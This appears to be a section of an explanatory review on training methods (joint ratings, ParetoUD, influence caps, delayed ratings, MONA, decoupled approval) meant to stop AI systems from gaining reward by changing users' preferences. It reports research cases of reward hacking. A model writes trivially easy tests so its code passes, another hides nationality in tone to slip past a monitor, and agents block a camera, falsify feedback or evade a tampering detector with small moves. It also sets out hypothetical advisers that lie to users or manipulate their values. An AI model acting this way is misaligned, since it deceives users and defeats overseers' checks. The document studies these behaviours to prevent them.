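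| Separate evaluator | Yes, but may miss misconduct if the transcript is withheld | Yes if the user stated their wishes beforehand, no if afterwards | Yes, if the evaluator may accept the user's new wishes | No: Li and colleagues used models as evaluators |
| Simulated original judgement | Yes, as far as the simulation is accurate | Yes if the user model is frozen, but the AI may gain from its errors | Only if the original user would have approved | Partly: people agreed with a generic simulated customer in ten comparisons |
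| Criteria the person would have had without the AI | Yes | Yes, but people may still change as a side effect | Mostly where the change was likely anyway | No: simulated users only |

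## Which designs limit the reward for changing people?

A developer can also accept that people change, let the changed person have a say, and try to ensure that the AI gains little by changing them. Some designs give a veto to the person as they were before the change, or cap the amount of change. Others alter how training assigns credit, so that the AI can't earn later reward for an early act of persuasion.

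### Asking both the earlier and the later person

The simplest rule takes the lower of two informed ratings, one by the criteria the person started with and one by the criteria they ended with. Ana's honest adviser (policy H) gets 7 from both, so it scores 7, and the liar (D) scores 2. The adviser that talks her out of wanting to work (C) gets 2 and 10, so it scores 2 and the persuasion adds nothing to its score. Samir's therapy (T) gets 3 and 9, so it scores 3, less than the 5 for leaving him alone.

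In all these cases, the original criteria give the lower rating, so using the lower rating has the same result as ignoring the later person's rating. The results differ when people end up less satisfied than they expected. Frightening the man who drinks too little water scores 0 by his original criteria but −5 by the ones he has after becoming anxious. Doing nothing scores −1, so an AI trained on the lower rating would leave him alone.

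The later person's veto can also do harm. Suppose a writing tutor teaches a student so well that she rates her year's work 8 by her old standards but 5 by her new ones. A second tutor teaches her little and praises her a lot, and she rates the work 6 by both. If the reward is the lower of the two ratings, the first tutor gets 5 and the second gets 6, so training favours the second tutor.

The rule still leaves some reward for changing people. If an AI could persuade Derek, the would-be poet, to like the life he had asked for, his later rating would rise, and the AI's score would rise with it until the score reached his original rating. The developer still has to estimate an informed rating by criteria the person may no longer hold. Nobody appears to have trained an AI on real people's ratings in this way yet.

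### Letting every possible version of the person object

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which they call ParetoUD (the last two letters stand for "unambiguous desirability"). The developer first keeps only those policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of criteria the person could come to hold:

expected total by θ under the policy ≥ expected total by θ if the AI does nothing, for every θ in Θ

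The developer then discards any remaining policy if another is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one.

This works well when influence only makes a person more generous, since they would still rather be left alone.

In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is inaction. By his original criteria, each conspiracy theory the AI shows him scores −100 instead of 10, so any policy that ever shows him one is worse than doing nothing. The result is the same if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, because the Bob he would become if left alone also has a veto. If the reward were instead the lower of his earlier and later ratings, training would keep a Bob who started as a conspiracy theorist that way, because he would rate a steady supply of conspiracy theories at 100 per step both before and after.

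Every version of the person that she could become has a veto, including versions that only a bad policy would create. Suppose a version of Ana who no longer cares about paid work rates policy H at 5, because it sends her down a slow route to a job she considers pointless. She rates a life in which the AI never said anything at 6. (Both numbers are invented.) Honest advice then fails the test because the AI could have followed policy C and turned Ana into this person, which an honest adviser would never have done.

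A developer could remove such criteria, but would then have to decide which ones should not count, and the rule was meant to avoid that decision. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits no useful action, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction in many real situations and conclude that developers need a further standard for judging changes in people.

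### Capping how much the AI may change someone

A cap leaves the rating unchanged and separately limits how much the person may change. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the AI maximises the ratings people give at each step, but it may only use policies that let people's criteria develop exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing.

Policies C and T break this condition. H and D meet it if the criteria cover only what Ana wants, and H beats D by 7 to 2 once she has seen the outcome. But Carroll and colleagues count beliefs as part of θ, so their condition, taken literally, would forbid even H, which changes what Ana believes about the course. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under the condition.

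Kanwal and Tran would allow some change. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a reference policy, and set two limits:

Δ(t) = distance between expected θ_t under the AI and expected θ_t under the reference policy

sum of Δ(t) over all steps ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

The reference can be something other than inaction. For a teaching assistant, they suggest, it could be a human tutor. An alternative is useful because, as they acknowledge, inaction works badly as a baseline for people whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

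The sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If an AI moves someone 5 units on the first of 100 days and they stay there, it uses 500 units of the budget B. The same move on the last day uses only 5, so the sum alone would do little to stop an AI that changed people just before they rated it. The other limit covers that case because, as written, it restricts how far the person can be from the reference at any moment. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but it applies however slowly the person got there.

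Neither limit distinguishes good changes from bad ones. If Ana's loss of ambition and Samir's new sociability are equally large, a cap permits both or forbids both. Within the cap, training still favours whichever change raises the ratings most. The formula also compares expected values, so it might show no influence when an AI is equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes.

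Kanwal and Tran add further conditions. One, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied people may be with what happened when they look back at the end. They judge it by their final criteria, as in final reward, so policies C and T would pass easily and only D would fail. Another condition is that the AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This rules out the lie in policy D, but it doesn't apply to moral disagreement, so an AI could still persuade Ana that work is unimportant.

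They also want to limit conflict between a person's short-term wants and their deeper commitments. An AI could meet that condition by talking Ana out of her difficult ambition, since she would then have less to feel torn about.

Their last proposal might do better. Under it, an AI that is unsure what someone wants should favour actions that preserve or widen the person's options, including their ability to revise their own views. Samir's therapy lets him do things he could not do before, whereas policy C narrows what Ana is willing to consider. But this is the only one of the five proposals that Kanwal and Tran don't write as a formula.

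Nobody appears to have tested any of these limits. Carroll and colleagues worked theirs out on toy examples in which they knew exactly how the person would change. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure distance, how large the budgets should be and which reference to use. A developer would also need a measure of change that doesn't rely on users' opinions of the AI. In the study of values by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of the models did not predict how far their values had moved, and the movement could be detected only in group averages. Those averages could help a developer cap an AI's average influence, but they would reveal little about how it had changed Ana.

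### Waiting and asking again

Another approach is to collect the rating after the person has spent some time away from the AI, so that the change can wear off. How much this helps depends on how quickly the change fades. Policy C adds 8 points to Ana's informed rating. After a week, less than a tenth of a point would remain if that effect halved every day, but 7.4 points would remain if it halved every two months. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had mostly gone by the next task, so a short break would have removed most of it. But they also cite an earlier study in which a single 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

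Users lose little by going without a shopping assistant during the wait, but taking a therapy assistant away from Samir for two months to get a rating less influenced by it could do him real harm.

Training on delayed ratings also favours changes that last. Suppose one way of persuading Ana wears off in three days and another lasts for years. Both may earn the AI a 10 if the rating is immediate, but only the lasting one does if the rating comes a month later, so the developer has selected for it. The delay does reveal whether someone's satisfaction depends on continued contact with the AI. If Samir still enjoys the chess club after two months without his assistant, his enjoyment no longer depends on it, though Ana's loss of ambition could also persist without the AI.

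### Rewarding each step on its own

An AI gains from changing people gradually because training credits early actions for later rewards. A remark in the first week that weakens Ana's wish to nurse can earn part of the 10 she gives months later. If training credited the remark only for what happened at that step, this source of reward would disappear.

That is the idea behind the method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

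reward now + expected rewards at all later steps

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + the overseer's approval of the action now

The overseer, a person or a model, judges how useful the action is likely to be later. The AI can therefore still learn to make plans, but only as far as the overseer can see why each step is useful. If the AI found an obscure sequence of actions that eventually led to a high rating, the early actions would get no extra reward.

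Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the AI to cheat over several steps. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, and for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, for example with the same answer every time, and then code that passed those tests and little else. The MONA version earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to program badly at the start, so that training would have something to improve.)

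This task resembles the problem of changing people. The tests set the standard for judging the program, so the model's first action determined how strictly its second would be judged. Similarly, an AI that lowers Ana's standards before giving her advice affects how strictly she will judge that advice.

In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but said that an English teacher with identical figures had very little money to spare. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not detect this. Under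 MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The last task was a small grid game in which the AI was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the AI can block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's published data, that the AI cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training, while after MONA training it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

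Those MONA figures depend on an ideal overseer that knows which moves are right. Heath replaced it with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run still showed no cheating, but the AI did what it was supposed to only 11.9 per cent of the time. These were small pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An AI that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it. The result therefore shows how much MONA depends on the overseer, but gives little evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe.

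In the worked examples, suppose the overseer is a clinician or careers adviser who knows what Ana and Samir said they wanted. The overseer would probably mark down remarks that wear away Ana's ambition, which would remove the incentive for policy C, but might approve each of Samir's outings as standard treatment for anxiety. MONA could therefore discourage policy C and still permit the therapy, and none of the vetoes or caps above can do both. However, it replaces the user's own rating with an expert's idea of a good life, and Samir would have rejected the therapy at the start.

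MONA does not prevent policy D, however. The lie about accreditation fits into one message, and an overseer who hasn't seen the course records may think it is excellent advice. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve such single-step problems, including sycophancy. They also prove that under MONA the AI still has an incentive to influence whoever gives approval for the current step.

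A single step can also be enough to change someone. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Bob rates a conspiracy theory after it has changed him, the AI gains from showing him even the first one. A short horizon therefore helps only if the steps are small and the overseer isn't the person the AI is changing. If the developer treats a three-hour conversation as one step, the AI has three hours to persuade the user.

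The other drawback is that the AI can't learn from results its overseer didn't foresee. If an odd-sounding exercise cured Samir's anxiety, ordinary training could reinforce it, but MONA would do so only if the overseer saw why it might work. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They intend it for future ones whose plans people can no longer check.

### Rating an action the AI did not take

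An older method tries to stop the AI's behaviour from affecting the rating of that behaviour. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the AI draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and is trained only on that approval.

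Suppose Ana would rate a plain answer 6 and a flattering answer 5, but flattery puts her in a mood that adds 4 points to whatever she rates next. If she rates the answer she received, the flattering answer gets 9 and the plain one gets 6. Under decoupled approval, she receives one answer and rates another. Her good mood is then equally likely to raise the rating of either kind of answer, so the plain one still scores 1 point higher on average.

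Uesato and colleagues prove that this works when the distortion has the form

observed approval = true approval of the proposed action + c

where c may depend on what the AI has done but not on which action it is asking about. Since the AI draws the two actions independently, c has the same average for every proposal and cancels out when training compares them. The proof also assumes that the true approval is accurate, so that the action people approve of most really is the best one in the long run.

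A person who has become more generous across the board fits this formula, but a person with new aims does not. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, his rating of conspiracy theories rises by 200 points and his rating of being left alone falls by 110. Let p be the probability that the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, and suppose he then rates a separately drawn proposal. The average ratings are

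proposal to show him one: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

proposal to leave him alone: −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

Leaving Bob alone gets a higher reward only while p is below about 35 per cent. Training would push an AI that rarely shows him conspiracy theories towards never doing so, and one that often shows them towards always doing so. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method might tolerate actions that raise their own ratings, as long as the AI seldom takes them. They consider their formula too strong an assumption for many real settings.

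The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could falsify the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
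| Reward the agent could not falsify | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. However, a program supplied the approval, and moving a block is very different from changing a person's mind.

The same experiment is a reason to be careful with caps on influence. Uesato and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty from a detector trained to recognise tampering. The detector caught almost every episode of an agent that had not trained against it, but the penalised agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time, and ended up tampering in 84 per cent of episodes. An AI that loses reward whenever a questionnaire registers a change in its users might similarly learn to change them in ways the questionnaire misses.

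A robot can propose an action without carrying it out, but a person can rate a chatbot's proposed message only by reading it. If the message is persuasive, it may change them while they rate it. Having someone else rate the message would protect the user, but that person could still be persuaded.

Later work by Farquhar and colleagues found a problem with a related idea. They returned to the loan task and replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulated result. After the AI had rewritten an application, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the AI's approval depended on how that decision turned out. The AI could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the frozen model detected. This shows that separating the AI from the source of its score isn't enough if the score still depends on results the AI can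 steer. It doesn't contradict the proof for decoupled approval, which doesn't use outcomes in this way.

### Which of these work with hindsight ratings?

Joint approval combines easily with ratings that take the outcome into account. The earlier and changed versions of the person judge the same facts, so both can see the lie in policy D, and the earlier version would reject policy C by their own criteria. A cap on influence also combines well with these ratings, provided that the developer measures influence separately from satisfaction. Reflective endorsement would add little to a rating given months later, because both rely on the changed person's criteria and would be wrong about Ana in the same way.

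Raters can wait before giving a hindsight rating, and the outcome may become clearer in the meantime. But a waiting period alone selects for lasting changes in people, so it still needs to be combined with a veto or a cap.

Short horizons are harder to combine with hindsight. If a developer used Ana's final rating to score each message she had received over three months, every score would again depend on what happened after the message, and the discouraging remark from the first week would get part of the credit for her 10. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on the results the AI achieves. They range from the safest, where the overseer only predicts how they would finish the task themselves, to the least safe, where the overseer watches the real results and adds up the rewards, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

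The overseer can still draw on earlier outcomes. For example, a clinician knows that gradual exposure helps from past patients whose treatment didn't involve the AI. But the design no longer limits the reward for changing people if the developer keeps retraining a model of the overseer on the AI's latest users, because changes the AI causes would then affect its future reward.

Farquhar and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation, and expect foresight to be safer for very capable systems. The choice depends on which error is more dangerous. An overseer using foresight can miss a lie like the one in policy D, while judging by outcomes can reward a change like the one in policy C. A short exchange with a requirement recorded in advance, such as a television with 8K resolution, gives the AI little room to change the person, so simulated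 outcomes seem the better choice. The case for judging each message by foresight is much stronger for months of conversation about how to live. One assistant could use both, with a simulated outcome to check its factual claims and an overseer to judge where the conversation is leading.

Decoupled approval can't use real outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have followed from a message the AI never sent. A simulator could supply an outcome, but the AI might then learn to steer the simulated user towards whatever scores well, as it did with the frozen decision-maker in the loan task.
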